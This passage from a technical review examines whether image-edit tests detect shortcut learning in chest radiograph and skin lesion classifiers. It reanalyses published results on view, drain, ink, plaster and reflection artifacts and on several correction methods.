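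Their editor, RadCF, converts a radiograph into noise, using the recorded view, sex, age and presence of effusion (fluid around the lungs). It then turns the same noise back into a radiograph with the other view. This is meant to preserve everything about the patient that the view does not affect.

To create the shortcut, the team selected images from the NIH collection so that effusions appeared mostly in PA images. This is the reverse of what they expect in hospitals, where patients with severe effusions are less mobile and so more likely to have an AP image. At the strongest of the ten levels, 81% of PA training images and 0.6% of AP images showed an effusion. At the weakest level, which the team describes as having no bias, the figures were 17.9% and 9.9%. The odds of an effusion were still about twice as high in PA images, so part of the 11% flip rate at this level may come from a weak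 shortcut.

The flip rate rose to 47% at the strongest level, and its rank correlation with the strength of the link was 0.94. The flip rate stayed steady on the control images described earlier, so the more biased classifiers weren't simply more sensitive to any change in the image. But those images weren't processed with RadCF, so they don't show how much of the flip rate comes from flaws in the editing. A closer control would use RadCF to change something unrelated to the planted link, such as the patient's age.

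The view edits seem to disturb signs of disease. A separate effusion classifier found the original effusion status in 72.6% of the images after a view edit, compared with 82.7% after an age edit. That classifier also makes mistakes on real radiographs, so the edits did not necessarily damage the other 27.4%. Fluid also spreads out differently when a patient lies down, so even a perfect view edit would have to redraw the effusion.

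This probably does not explain the rise from 11% to 47%, since the same editor produced the images at every level. But it makes the flip rate at any single level hard to interpret, because a flip might mean either that the classifier used the view or that the effusion became harder to see.

### Where the flip rate and the AUROC gap part ways

In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues trained classifiers at three of the ten levels and reported the flip rate and the AUROC gap between AP and PA images. These results are for classifiers with no treatment against the shortcut. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over five training runs, each tested on different patients.

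| Level of the link | Flip rate after view edit | AUROC gap between views | AUROC, real images | AUROC, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.070 (0.022) | 0.081 (0.012) | 0.841 (0.018) | 0.748 (0.021) |
| 0.75 | 0.253 (0.042) | 0.062 (0.023) | 0.816 (0.014) | 0.663 (0.021) |
| 0.95 | 0.593 (0.197) | 0.084 (0.054) | 0.703 (0.036) | 0.531 (0.039) |

The flip rate rises more than eightfold while the AUROC gap hardly changes, as expected if the shortcut mainly shifts all the scores for one view together. The gap is also an absolute difference, so it would not show a change in which view has the higher AUROC.

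AUROC on real images fell by 0.14 as the training link between view and effusion was strengthened. This link was probably much weaker in the test images, although Xing and colleagues argue that the test images share the bias and that ordinary accuracy therefore misses the shortcut. At the strongest level, a classifier that used only the view would have an AUROC of about 0.96 on images with the training link. The actual classifier seems to have relied heavily on the view, yet it reached only 0.703. If the link was indeed weaker in the test images, the fall in AUROC is evidence of the shortcut from real images, and it agrees with the flip rate. Some of the fall could also come from having very few AP images with effusions to learn from, only 31 at the strongest level.

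The team also tried three treatments. Upsampling repeats training images from the rarer combinations of view and effusion. Random augmentation adds copies with ordinary changes such as cropping and rotation. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies with the view edited. These are the results at the strongest level:

| Treatment | Flip rate | AUROC gap between views | AUROC, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
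| None | 0.593 (0.197) | 0.084 (0.054) | 0.703 (0.036) |
| Upsampling | 0.468 (0.092) | 0.030 (0.012) | 0.734 (0.024) |
| Random augmentation | 0.655 (0.062) | 0.036 (0.027) | 0.714 (0.021) |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.115 (0.020) | 0.071 (0.032) | 0.712 (0.042) |

Of the four treatments, counterfactual augmentation has by far the lowest flip rate but only the third-smallest AUROC gap. Random augmentation has the highest flip rate but the second-smallest gap. The rank correlation between the two measures is zero, although it could easily have come out differently with only four treatments and such large standard deviations. The low flip rate of counterfactual augmentation is well outside the variation between runs, but its AUROC gap is not clearly different from that of the untreated classifier.

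A developer would probably care most about the last column. Counterfactual augmentation cut the flip rate from 59% to 12% but raised AUROC on real images by only 0.009, much less than the variation between runs. The classifier may have stopped using the view without getting better at finding effusions. Or it may have learned to ignore RadCF's view edits while still using the view in real radiographs. To guard against the second possibility, the team used one version of RadCF for the training copies and another for the test. This is sensible, but two versions of the same editor may share flaws. Error rates on real AP and PA images, separately for patients with and without effusions, would help show which explanation is right.

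The flip rate also has a weakness, because it can rise without the classifier making greater use of the view. At the weakest level, upsampling tripled the flip rate from 0.070 (0.022) to 0.214 (0.055), while AUROC on real images and the gap between views barely changed. The likely reason is the fixed threshold of 0.5. Only 13% of the training images at this level showed an effusion, so most of the untreated classifier's scores were probably far below 0.5, where a moderate change does not alter the decision. Upsampling makes effusions more common in training and so moves scores closer to the threshold. Choosing each classifier's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on real images would make the comparison fairer.

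### From planted shortcuts to ordinary classifiers

Planting a shortcut in the training data is a good way to check whether an edit test works at all. If the flip rate did not rise when every diseased training image had a pacemaker, the test would not be trustworthy on an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained without a link between the artifact and the label shows how much scores move when there is little or no shortcut. The edits of pacemakers, rulers, smiles and view pass both checks. The drain edits pass for insertion, but the removal result needs to be explained before it can count as a pass.

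It is harder to tell from these experiments whether the edit test predicts errors on real images. A stronger link in training increases both the effect measured by the edit test and the error rate on real images, so the two will be correlated across strengths as long as each responds to the link at all. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) reports that reliance on a shortcut also depended on the strength of the link in experiments without edited images, which included detecting effusions with the patient's sex as the shortcut. A developer choosing between two classifiers trained on the same data can't rely on a correlation across strengths, because the link is equally strong for both.

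Ordinary links can also be much weaker than the planted ones. If the negative images mirror the positive ones, the presence of the artifact multiplies the odds of disease by 9 in the 75% training sets. The rough figures given earlier for size references in skin images imply a factor of 2.6. Even at the 75% link, the natural effect of rulers was too small to measure reliably with about 500 balanced images. The planted links may be fairly realistic for drains, however, since 80% of the pneumothorax images in the NIH test set had one.

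Selecting real images does not isolate the artifact either, because the classifiers can also learn whatever tends to accompany a pacemaker or drain, and the AUROC drop includes the effect of this. Pasting the artifact into randomly chosen training images, as with the square on the dogs, would avoid this problem, but the natural test would then contain no real artifacts.

A better comparison would hold the link constant and vary the classifiers. A team could train 30 networks of different types on one training set with a 75% link, then check whether those with the largest edit effects also have the largest natural error gaps. Xing and colleagues may already have data for a small version of this. At their strongest level, the flip rates of the five untreated classifiers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so the edits affected some far more than others. The paper gives only averages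 and standard deviations, but results for each run would show whether the classifiers with the highest flip rates also made the most errors on real images where relying on the view would give the wrong answer.

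## What studies of skin images show

Most studies of skin images test classifiers trained on archive photographs, where clinics unintentionally created any links between artifacts and diagnoses. Several studies report results for the same classifier on edited and unedited images, usually to compare ways of correcting it. This section starts with surgical ink because it allows a check that needs no image editing.

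### Ink on the skin

A dermatologist can photograph a harmless mole, draw beside it with a surgical pen, and photograph it again. The first photograph is x°, the picture without the artifact, and the second contains real ink. Other tests lack x°. If the classifier's score rises, the ink caused the rise, because neither photograph was edited and both show the same mole.

Two years before its work on scale bars, Winkler's group studied how gentian violet, a purple surgical ink, affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019). The markings raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and significantly lowered the network's specificity, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). The comparison is direct evidence about real ink where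 someone drew the marks on the skin between two photographs, and an ordinary insertion test where someone added them on a computer.

Winkler and colleagues later found that scale bars also caused false alarms. According to Physician's Weekly, the program in that study, Moleanalyzer-pro, had been trained on more than 150,000 images, so a large training set did not prevent these errors. Both studies are several years old and tested the products of that time.

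Archive photographs with ink are harder to interpret. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept photographs with surgical markings in its data and mentions a theoretical risk that doctors outline the more suspicious lesions, such as thick melanomas. If they do, inked lesions will get higher scores even from a network unaffected by ink.

The direction of the effect also depends on the training data. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that ink in the 2019 competition images was associated mainly with two harmless diagnoses. A network trained on those images might therefore lower its melanoma score when ink is present, instead of raising false alarms as Winkler's network did.

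### Pasted reflections and real artifacts

Bareeva's team also published the figures that come closest to a comparison of the two tests. They trained three networks to sort the 2019 images into eight diagnoses, and looked for artifacts associated with particular diagnoses. Plasters were associated with common moles, ink with common moles and benign keratoses (harmless growths), and bright spots of reflected light with benign keratoses.

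For the edit test, the team cut reflections out of real photographs and pasted them onto artifact-free test images. For the other test, they measured accuracy on unedited photographs that contained any of the three artifacts. These are the results before any correction:

| Network | No artifact | Pasted reflection | Real artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 50.1% | 80.4% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 20.1% | 78.6% |
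| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 57.9% | 83.9% |

Pasted reflections lowered accuracy by 27 to 59 percentage points, but accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower on images with real artifacts than on artifact-free images. Of the networks tested, VGG16 lost the most accuracy on pasted reflections and the least on real artifacts.

A strong shortcut could produce both columns, even though they seem to contradict each other. For example, a network might label every image with a reflection as a benign keratosis. If 10% of the test images show keratoses, its accuracy with pasted reflections would be 10%. On photographs with real reflections, it could be nearly perfect, because most of those lesions are keratoses. The shortcut conflicts with the correct diagnosis in most of the pasted images but aligns with it in most of the real ones. Pooling the eight diagnoses hides this, as does pooling ink and plasters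 with the reflections in the real group.

There is some evidence that the networks do use the real artifacts. Bareeva and colleagues traced each prediction back to the pixels that contributed to it. On the real photographs, the area of the artifact accounted for 9% of the total contribution in ResNet18, 11% in EfficientNet-B0 and 18% in VGG16. On images with pasted reflections, VGG16 again had the highest share, at 46%.

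However, the edit test may have put VGG16 at a disadvantage. The team cut out the reflections using heatmaps from a VGG16 network trained on the same collection, so the cut-outs kept the parts of a reflection that this type of network responds to. This could exaggerate VGG16's loss of accuracy relative to the other networks.

The group of real images is also small. It probably contained 56 photographs, because every accuracy published for it matches a whole number of correct images out of 56. The 95% confidence interval for ResNet18's 80.4% accuracy would then run from about 68% to 89%. The three networks would have classified 45, 44 and 47 images correctly, and these differences are too small to rank them.

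A fair comparison would use one artifact and one true diagnosis. Plasters on common moles would be a good choice because, according to Pahde and colleagues, plasters in the 2019 images occur only beside common moles. If a network uses plasters as a shortcut, it should make fewer errors on moles with plasters than on moles without them, and erasing the plasters should raise its error rate.

The more dangerous case is a melanoma next to a plaster, because the network might classify the melanoma as harmless. Bareeva and colleagues cite *Interpretations are useful*, the 2019 paper on training networks to ignore irrelevant features, for the example of melanoma detectors that used plasters as evidence against cancer. A team can paste plasters onto melanomas and count how many the network then misses, but these images can't confirm the result, because none of them shows a melanoma that was photographed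 with a plaster.

### A correction that worked only on pasted artifacts

Bareeva and colleagues tried to correct the networks without retraining them. A network represents each image as a long list of numbers called activations. The team compared the activations of the same images with and without pasted artifacts to find the direction in which each artifact shifts the activations. The correction sets an image's position along those directions to the average for artifact-free images.

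Applying this to every image also disturbs images that need no correction, so the team tried applying it only under certain conditions. One condition is that the network predicts a diagnosis linked to an artifact. Another is that a separate detector, trained on real artifacts, finds one in the image. Each table cell gives accuracy with pasted reflections, then accuracy on real artifacts, both in per cent.

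| When the correction applies | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50.1 / 80.4 | 20.1 / 78.6 | 57.9 / 83.9 |
| Always | 45.1 / 80.4 | 56.8 / 76.8 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| Predicted diagnosis goes with an artifact | 59.5 / 80.4 | 47.7 / 78.6 | 65.7 / 58.9 |
| Detector finds an artifact | 46.2 / 82.1 | 27.6 / 82.1 | 59.8 / 60.7 |
| Both conditions hold | 50.3 / 80.4 | 27.4 / 83.9 | 63.0 / 58.9 |

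Nine of the twelve corrections raised accuracy with pasted reflections. Of those nine, two also raised accuracy on real artifacts, three left it unchanged and four lowered it. Most of these changes amount to three images or fewer, so they mean little. The exception is EfficientNet-B0, for which the correction that helped most on pasted reflections raised accuracy on them from 57.9% to 65.7% but lowered accuracy on real artifacts from 83.9% to 58.9%. If the real-artifact group had 56 images, the number of correct answers fell from 47 to 33.

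The real artifacts mostly point to the right diagnosis, so a correction that stops a network from using them should lower its accuracy somewhat. But the published figures suggest a worse problem for EfficientNet-B0, which may have given all 56 lesions the same diagnosis after two of the four corrections. Its accuracy after each of those two was 60.7%, which is what it would score by giving every lesion the same diagnosis if 34 of them had it.

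After those two corrections, the network had probably started to call every lesion with a real artifact a common mole. The F1 scores support this. F1 is calculated for each diagnosis and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. If the network gave all 56 images the same diagnosis and was right on 34, F1 would be 75.6% for that diagnosis and zero for the others. If the group contained four diagnoses, the average would be 18.9%, which is the published figure for both corrections.

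Before the correction, the network had recognised at least 13 of the 22 lesions with other diagnoses. If it had only stopped using the artifacts, it should still have recognised some of them from the lesion itself.

The problem appeared only on real photographs with artifacts, so a developer could easily have missed it. When the correction was applied only if both conditions held, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on artifact-free images barely changed, from 85.3% to 84.4%, and its accuracy on images with pasted reflections rose by 5 points.

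### What pasted artifacts do inside the network

The same paper contains a possible explanation. Bareeva and colleagues calculated each artifact's direction in two ways, from pairs of images with and without a pasted artifact and from real photographs with and without one. They then measured how closely each direction matched the changes that pasting caused. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. Each cell lists the similarity for the direction learned from pasted artifacts, then for the one learned from real photographs.

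| Network | Reflection | Plaster | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.62 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.17 | 0.41 / 0.19 |
| VGG16 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.59 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.44 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.45 / −0.08 | 0.44 / −0.01 |

In EfficientNet-B0, the direction that distinguishes real photographs with plasters from other photographs is almost unrelated to the change caused by pasting in a plaster. The same is true of ink. The corrections used directions learned from pasted artifacts, so in this network they may have removed the wrong directions.

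Case mix, as well as unrealistic edits, can lower the similarity. Real photographs with plasters differ from other photographs in diagnosis, and perhaps in camera and clinic, and the second direction includes these differences. The team could help separate the two causes by calculating the second direction within one diagnosis, for example from common moles with and without plasters.

The removed directions may also have carried signs of disease. In ResNet18, artifact-free photographs with pale skin or white patches had high activations along the reflection direction, and Bareeva and colleagues suggest that these features could matter for the diagnosis. That would help explain why applying the correction to every image lowered accuracy on artifact-free photographs by 16 to 34 points.

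Three networks are too few to show whether a low similarity predicts that a correction will fail on real artifacts. ResNet18 also had low similarity for plasters and ink, but its accuracy on real artifacts held up. Still, the comparison takes little effort and needs no diagnoses, so it is a useful early warning.

### Does an invented artifact pick the right correction?

Developers often add an artificial artifact to the training images when they compare corrections, because they then know exactly which images contain it. The results are useful for real artifacts only if the same corrections work on both kinds. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) compared corrections for a real artifact, plasters, with corrections for an artificial one, text they had inserted into 10% of the melanoma training images.

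They tested four methods. RRR penalises a network during further training if its output is sensitive to pixels inside the artifact. CDEP, the method from *Interpretations are useful*, does the same with another measure of importance. The other two use the artifact's direction in the network's activations. p-ClArC removes the artifact's contribution when the network is in use, while a-ClArC adds it to every image during further training so that it stops being informative.

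The test images contained either plasters cut out of real photographs or the same kind of text as in training. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, first with pasted plasters and then with inserted text. The text figures come from separate networks trained on the images with text.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 / 19.1 | 76.8 / 35.6 | 80.1 / 30.2 |
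| RRR | 74.4 / 32.4 | 77.1 / 75.7 | 80.1 / 65.9 |
| CDEP | 72.3 / 18.9 | 77.5 / 59.4 | not tested |
| p-ClArC | 73.0 / 19.1 | 75.9 / 34.4 | 80.4 / 29.8 |
| a-ClArC | 73.1 / 21.0 | 76.2 / 45.3 | 80.1 / 79.4 |

For VGG-16, the four correction methods rank in the same order for plasters and text. For ResNet-18, only RRR and CDEP change places. This changes which method is best, but their accuracies with plasters differ by only 0.4 points, about ten images in a test set of roughly 2,500. For EfficientNet-B0, the best method also differs, but the ranking for plasters means little because no correction changed accuracy with plasters by more than 0.3 points. The most effective correction for text, a-ClArC, raised accuracy with text from 30.2% to 79.4% and made no difference with plasters.

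The size of the improvement with text doesn't carry over to plasters. In ResNet-18, RRR gained 40 points with text and 0.3 points with plasters. But plasters had lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points compared with the original test images, while text had lowered it by 54 to 68.

Part of that difference may come from which diagnosis each artifact favours. Text pushes a network towards melanoma, which is wrong for most of the test images, whereas a plaster pushes it towards common mole, which is right for about half of them. A network could therefore rely heavily on plasters and lose little overall accuracy. The share of melanomas missed when a plaster is pasted beside them would be the important figure, and overall accuracy doesn't measure it.

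Pahde and colleagues then used RRR to correct the VGG-16 network for ink, plasters and rulers in turn. The share of the network's evidence that came from the artifact fell from 18% to 15% for ink, from 46% to 16% for plasters, and from 24% to 9% for rulers. Accuracy on images with the artifact pasted in changed much less, rising from 71.8% to 72.4% for ink, from 71.5% to 74.5% for plasters, and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers. Accuracy on the original test images stayed at about 80%.

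The corrected network therefore still did 5 to 8 points worse when an artifact was pasted in. It may still have been using the artifacts, but a pasted plaster or ruler can also cover part of the lesion, as the paper points out, which would lower any network's accuracy. To separate these two explanations, the team could have pasted patches of plain skin of the same size and shape in the same places.

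None of these tests measures errors on photographs in which a dermatologist had placed the artifact. The plasters and rulers have real colours and textures, but they appear in different positions and beside different lesions than in the original photographs.

### The microscope circle

In their 2025 paper, Pahde and colleagues inserted a black circle, like the view down a microscope, into 20% of the melanoma images used to train their networks. When they added the circle to every test image, the networks labelled 85–88% of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, up from 2–4%.

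The best correction depended on the network. For VGG16 it was RRR, which raised accuracy on images with the circle from 25% to 73%. For ResNet50 it was RR-ClArC, which raised accuracy from 28% to 76%. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to the artifact's direction in the activations instead of to its pixels. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, RR-ClArC raised accuracy only from 27% to 31%, while RRR raised it to 59%.

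RRR was the best of the tested methods for VGG-16 on plasters, text and the circle. This is mild evidence that testing on a planted artifact can identify a good correction for a given type of network, but it gives no reason to expect the same method to be best for another type.

The edit test can also miss damage to ordinary images. In VGG16, p-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the circle from 25% to 58% but lowered it on images without the circle from 85% to 42%. The damage is easy to see here because the team reported both figures.

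The same collection contains 795 photographs with a real black circle, the natural counterpart of the inserted one. A team could compare false-positive rates among harmless lesions with and without a real circle, before and after the correction. If RR-ClArC also removed the effect of real circles, the gap between the two rates should shrink to whatever differences in case mix contribute. Nobody seems to have published this test, though the images and labels it needs already exist.

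### When accuracy on clean images improves

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe a method for finding what individual neurons respond to. They applied it to a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma from other lesions. Some neurons responded to rulers, plasters or reddened skin. The network used plasters and red skin strongly as evidence against melanoma, and used rulers slightly more as evidence for melanoma than against it.

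The team tried two remedies. The first was switching off (pruning) 40 of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output. The second was retraining the network after removing training images with artifacts and pasting hand-made artifacts onto some of the rest. Both remedies raised accuracy on real photographs without artifacts. For melanoma, the paper reports one pair of figures for both remedies, a rise from 71.4% to 72.8%.

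Dreyer and colleagues pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs onto artifact-free test images and gave other images a reddish tint. The pruned network remained highly sensitive to these changes. The red tint still reduced its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity.

The improvement on real images need not contradict the lack of improvement on edited ones. The real photographs contained no artifacts, so they could not show whether the network still used them. The small rise in accuracy, about 7 more melanomas recognised in every 500, is compatible with the network relying on artifacts almost as much as before.

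The retrained network passed a harder test than many others do, because it was trained on hand-made artifacts and tested on artifacts cut from photographs. Its lower sensitivity therefore isn't just due to familiarity with one set of pasted objects. However, it could still have learned to ignore anything that looks pasted. Its error rate on photographs with real rulers and plasters would help show whether it did.

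Reddened skin can come from the lighting or the camera, but it can also come from inflammation, which a doctor might want to consider. Some of the fall in accuracy with the red tint could therefore reflect a legitimate use of colour, unlike a fall caused by adding a ruler, which gives a dermatologist no information about the disease.

### How the studies compare

The table includes two earlier results, one from Weng and colleagues on rulers and one from Bissoto and colleagues on trap splits. The last column shows whether each study's result on edited images agrees with its result on real images.

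| Study | Artifact | Edit result | Real-image result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* | Ink | Marked moles cause more false alarms | The same result, where the ink was drawn on the skin | One result serves for both |
| Winkler and colleagues, 2021 | Scale bars | Four of six bars lower specificity | No significant difference between real and pasted bars | Yes |
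| Weng and colleagues | Rulers | Scores change more as the training link strengthens | AUROC drop also grows | Yes, in order |
| Bissoto and colleagues, 2022 | Several | Replacing the surroundings raises AUROC from 0.58 to over 0.72 | Poor AUROC on the unedited trap set | Yes, but the edit removed more than artifacts |
| Bareeva and colleagues, before correction | Reflections pasted; reflections, ink and plasters real | Accuracy falls by 27 to 59 points | Accuracy is 1 to 3 points lower | Can't tell: mostly conflicting images against mostly aligned ones |
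| Bareeva and colleagues, corrected EfficientNet-B0 | As above | Accuracy rises by up to 8 points | Accuracy falls by 23 to 25 points | No |
| Pahde and colleagues, 2023 | Plasters, ink, rulers | Corrections help by up to 3 points | No separate result for real artifacts | Can't tell |
| Pahde and colleagues, 2025 | Microscope circle | Best corrections help by 32 to 48 points | No result for real circles | Can't tell |
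| Dreyer and colleagues | Rulers, plasters, red skin | Pruned network stays highly sensitive | Accuracy rises slightly on artifact-free images | Can't tell: no artifacts in the real images |

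## What studies of chest radiographs show

For chest drains, the evidence from real images is stronger than the evidence from edited images. Researchers in Munich collected hundreds of radiographs that show a drain but no pneumothorax, a combination that is scarce in most public collections. The main studies of edited images cover more situations, including COVID-19, but do not report how the same classifiers performed on real images of the same kind.

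### Treated and untreated pneumothoraces

Besides the gap in AUROC between cases with and without drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report positive predictive values of 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without. Part of that difference arises because the test set had four times as many cases with drains. If both values were calculated from the same false positives, the classifier detected six times as many cases with drains as without, so its sensitivity was about 1.5 times as high for cases with drains.

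The team also showed that a developer could have noticed the problem without drain labels. They used a program to group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features. In a group with many errors, 17% of the images had a drain, compared with 84% in a group with few errors.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the gap of 0.08 on CheXpert images using networks trained on their largest training set. They also trained networks on smaller sets and tested all the networks, including those trained on the largest set, on NIH images. The table gives AUROC for pneumothorax cases with and without drains, averaged over three training sets of each size.

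| Training images | CheXpert, drains | CheXpert, no drains | NIH, drains | NIH, no drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 24,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Training on six times as much data narrowed the gap only slightly. The gap was larger on the NIH images, which came from a hospital not included in the training data. This may be because a plastic tube looks much the same everywhere, while the faint signs of a collapsed lung are harder to recognise in images from unfamiliar equipment.

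Newer networks show the same pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six networks trained to match radiographs with text. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a measure based on precision and sensitivity when the pneumothorax cases had drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had an AUROC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another collection, so it had little ability to detect the condition that the absence of drains could reduce.

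There is at least one counterexample. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, describe a program that first finds the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. They report that it performed about equally well on images with and without chest tubes. If untreated cases, which have no chest tube, were always harder to see, this program should have done worse on them too, unless its test cases were unusual.

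### Real drains without a pneumothorax

Those comparisons mostly concern missed pneumothoraces. Testing for false alarms requires images with a drain but no pneumothorax. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested CheXNet, a well-known network trained on the NIH collection, on radiographs from a Munich hospital. Of the 4,782 radiographs without pneumothorax, 627 showed a drain. All the patients were lying on their backs.

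When the pneumothorax cases had drains and the other images did not, CheXNet's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the size of the pneumothorax. When the drains were instead in the images without a pneumothorax, it was 0.59 for pneumothoraces under 1 cm, 0.48 for those of 1 to 2 cm and 0.55 for larger ones. CheXNet barely distinguished an untreated pneumothorax from a drain with no pneumothorax, even when the collapse was large. On upright emergency radiographs with no tubes in either group, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for radiology residents.

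*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, used half of the same collection, so the two are not independent. But its counts help with the question of case mix. Among pneumothoraces on one side of the chest, 40% of the 507 with drains were under 1 cm and 28% were over 2 cm. Among the 170 without drains, the figures were 41% and 32%. Doctors at this hospital evidently did not reserve drains for pneumothoraces that looked large, so size can't explain the gap there.

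Rueckel and colleagues also compared two of their own networks. The first was trained on diagnoses, and 47% of its pneumothorax images also had outlines of the collapsed lung. Its AUROC was 0.77 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without. The second had outlines for all of its pneumothorax images, and its AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.83. When only the images without pneumothorax contained drains, the first network did no better than chance, while the second did significantly better, at least for pneumothoraces over 1 cm. The second network was also trained on radiographs from additional hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the difference.

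For both networks, AUROC generally fell as more of the images without pneumothorax contained drains. Images with drains therefore tended to score higher even among images without pneumothorax. An edit test should show errors in the same direction if inserting a drain causes false alarms.

### What the MedCLIP study measured

The 2026 study of MedCLIP by Pedersen and colleagues has much larger groups, but its results are harder to interpret:

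| NIH test images | Labelled with a drain | Labelled without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,692 | 973 |
| No pneumothorax | 10,494 | 12,437 |

According to these labels, 46% of the images without pneumothorax have a drain. In the Munich collection, where many patients were critically ill, the share was 13%. A network generated the NIH labels for this class, and it probably marked many images that have no drain. Pedersen and colleagues found that it also missed drains in other images. Among the images without pneumothorax, the group labeled as having a drain and the group labeled as having none are therefore both likely to include images with and without drains.

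The team attached 17 small classifiers to successive layers of the network and plotted their confidence. They took the measure from Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, who define confidence as the distance between a score and 0.5:

confidence = |s(x) − 0.5|

In the later layers, confidence was higher for images with a drain and no pneumothorax than for images with neither. The drains could have either raised or lowered the pneumothorax scores, because scores of 0.3 and 0.7 both have a confidence of 0.2. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the curves separate late in the network, as they did for the small artificial marks in Boland's experiments. However, a pneumothorax is also confined to part of the image, so its real signs might appear late too.

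The published AUROCs don't settle the question either. Given the group sizes and the small gap between the AUROCs with and without drains, the overall AUROC of 0.839 is consistent with both cross-group AUROCs being about 0.85, which would suggest no shortcut. It is equally consistent with 0.95 for aligned images and 0.64 for conflicting ones, which would suggest a strong shortcut. Publishing the two cross-group AUROCs, or the average scores, would settle it.

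Kina and Petersen did report the direction of the errors for another network, MedImageInsight. On a balanced test set, their pneumothorax classifier built on this network scored images with drains too high and images without drains too low.

Pedersen and colleagues also tested pneumothorax detection on PadChest, a Spanish collection, dividing the images by scanner instead of by drain. One scanner's group had only four pneumothorax cases, so its confidence curve is unreliable and its AUROC of 0.852 has no interval. The other scanner, made by Philips, had 78 cases and an AUROC of 0.801. The overall AUROC was 0.875, higher than for either scanner alone. To produce that result, Philips images with a pneumothorax must have scored higher than the other scanner's images without one in at least 94% of comparisons. The classifier therefore tended to give Philips images higher scores even without a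 pneumothorax, because of the scanner, the patients or both.

### Why devices are harder to study than rulers

A drain treats the disease that the classifier is looking for, whereas a ruler doesn't change a mole. Patients with drains are often in intensive care, where staff take radiographs with mobile machines while the patient lies down. Rueckel and colleagues mention that such patients have more coexisting illnesses and that their images are more often rotated or tilted. All of these differences are part of the case mix.

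Treatment also makes the diagnosis less certain. Some air may remain around a drained lung without being visible on the radiograph, so a radiologist may record no pneumothorax when a small one is still there. Rueckel and colleagues think a network probably could not detect it either, but if one can, some of its apparent false alarms are correct.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows an editing failure that Weng and colleagues warned about. A generative model told to remove a pneumothorax, with no restriction on where it could make changes, also removed the drain. The resulting image can't be used to test whether the drain alone causes a false alarm.

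### Erasing the pneumothorax but keeping the drain

RadEdit, the method introduced in that paper, uses two masks to prevent this. The edit mask marks what should change, such as the collapsed part of the lung. The keep mask marks what must stay, such as the drain. Like the editor that Weng and colleagues built, RadEdit adds noise to the radiograph and uses a diffusion model to remove it step by step:

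1. Inside the edit mask, it follows a text instruction for a normal chest, "No acute cardiopulmonary process".
2. Outside the edit mask, it follows no instruction but can make small adjustments, so that no visible seam appears at the border.
3. After each step, the program restores the original content inside the keep mask.

Another network then compares the change in the image with the intended change in its description, and the team discards poor matches.

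The team used this method to test two kinds of shortcut. For pneumothorax, they used the CANDID-PTX collection, in which only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. They erased the pneumothorax from images with drains and kept about 630 edited copies. For COVID-19, they erased signs of the disease from 2,774 images but left everything outside the marked areas unchanged, including the letters that hospitals place on radiographs to show left and right.

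For each disease, the researchers compared a classifier that was likely to have learned the shortcut with a more robust one. The first COVID-19 classifier learned from positive and negative images from different sources, so it could use the hospital's markings. The more robust one learned from both kinds of image from the same source. For pneumothorax, the more robust classifier also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain, an idea taken from Rueckel and colleagues.

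| Classifier | Accuracy, real test set | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, diagnosis only | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, with outlines | 93.7% | 81.7% |

None of the edited images should show a pneumothorax, so every error on them is a false alarm. The ordinary pneumothorax classifier gave false alarms on 82% of them. The real test sets contain images with and without a pneumothorax, so the fall from 93.3% to 17.9% does not measure the drain's effect. To measure it, the team would need the false-alarm rate on copies of the same images with both the pneumothorax and the drain erased.

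### Nobody scored the matching real images

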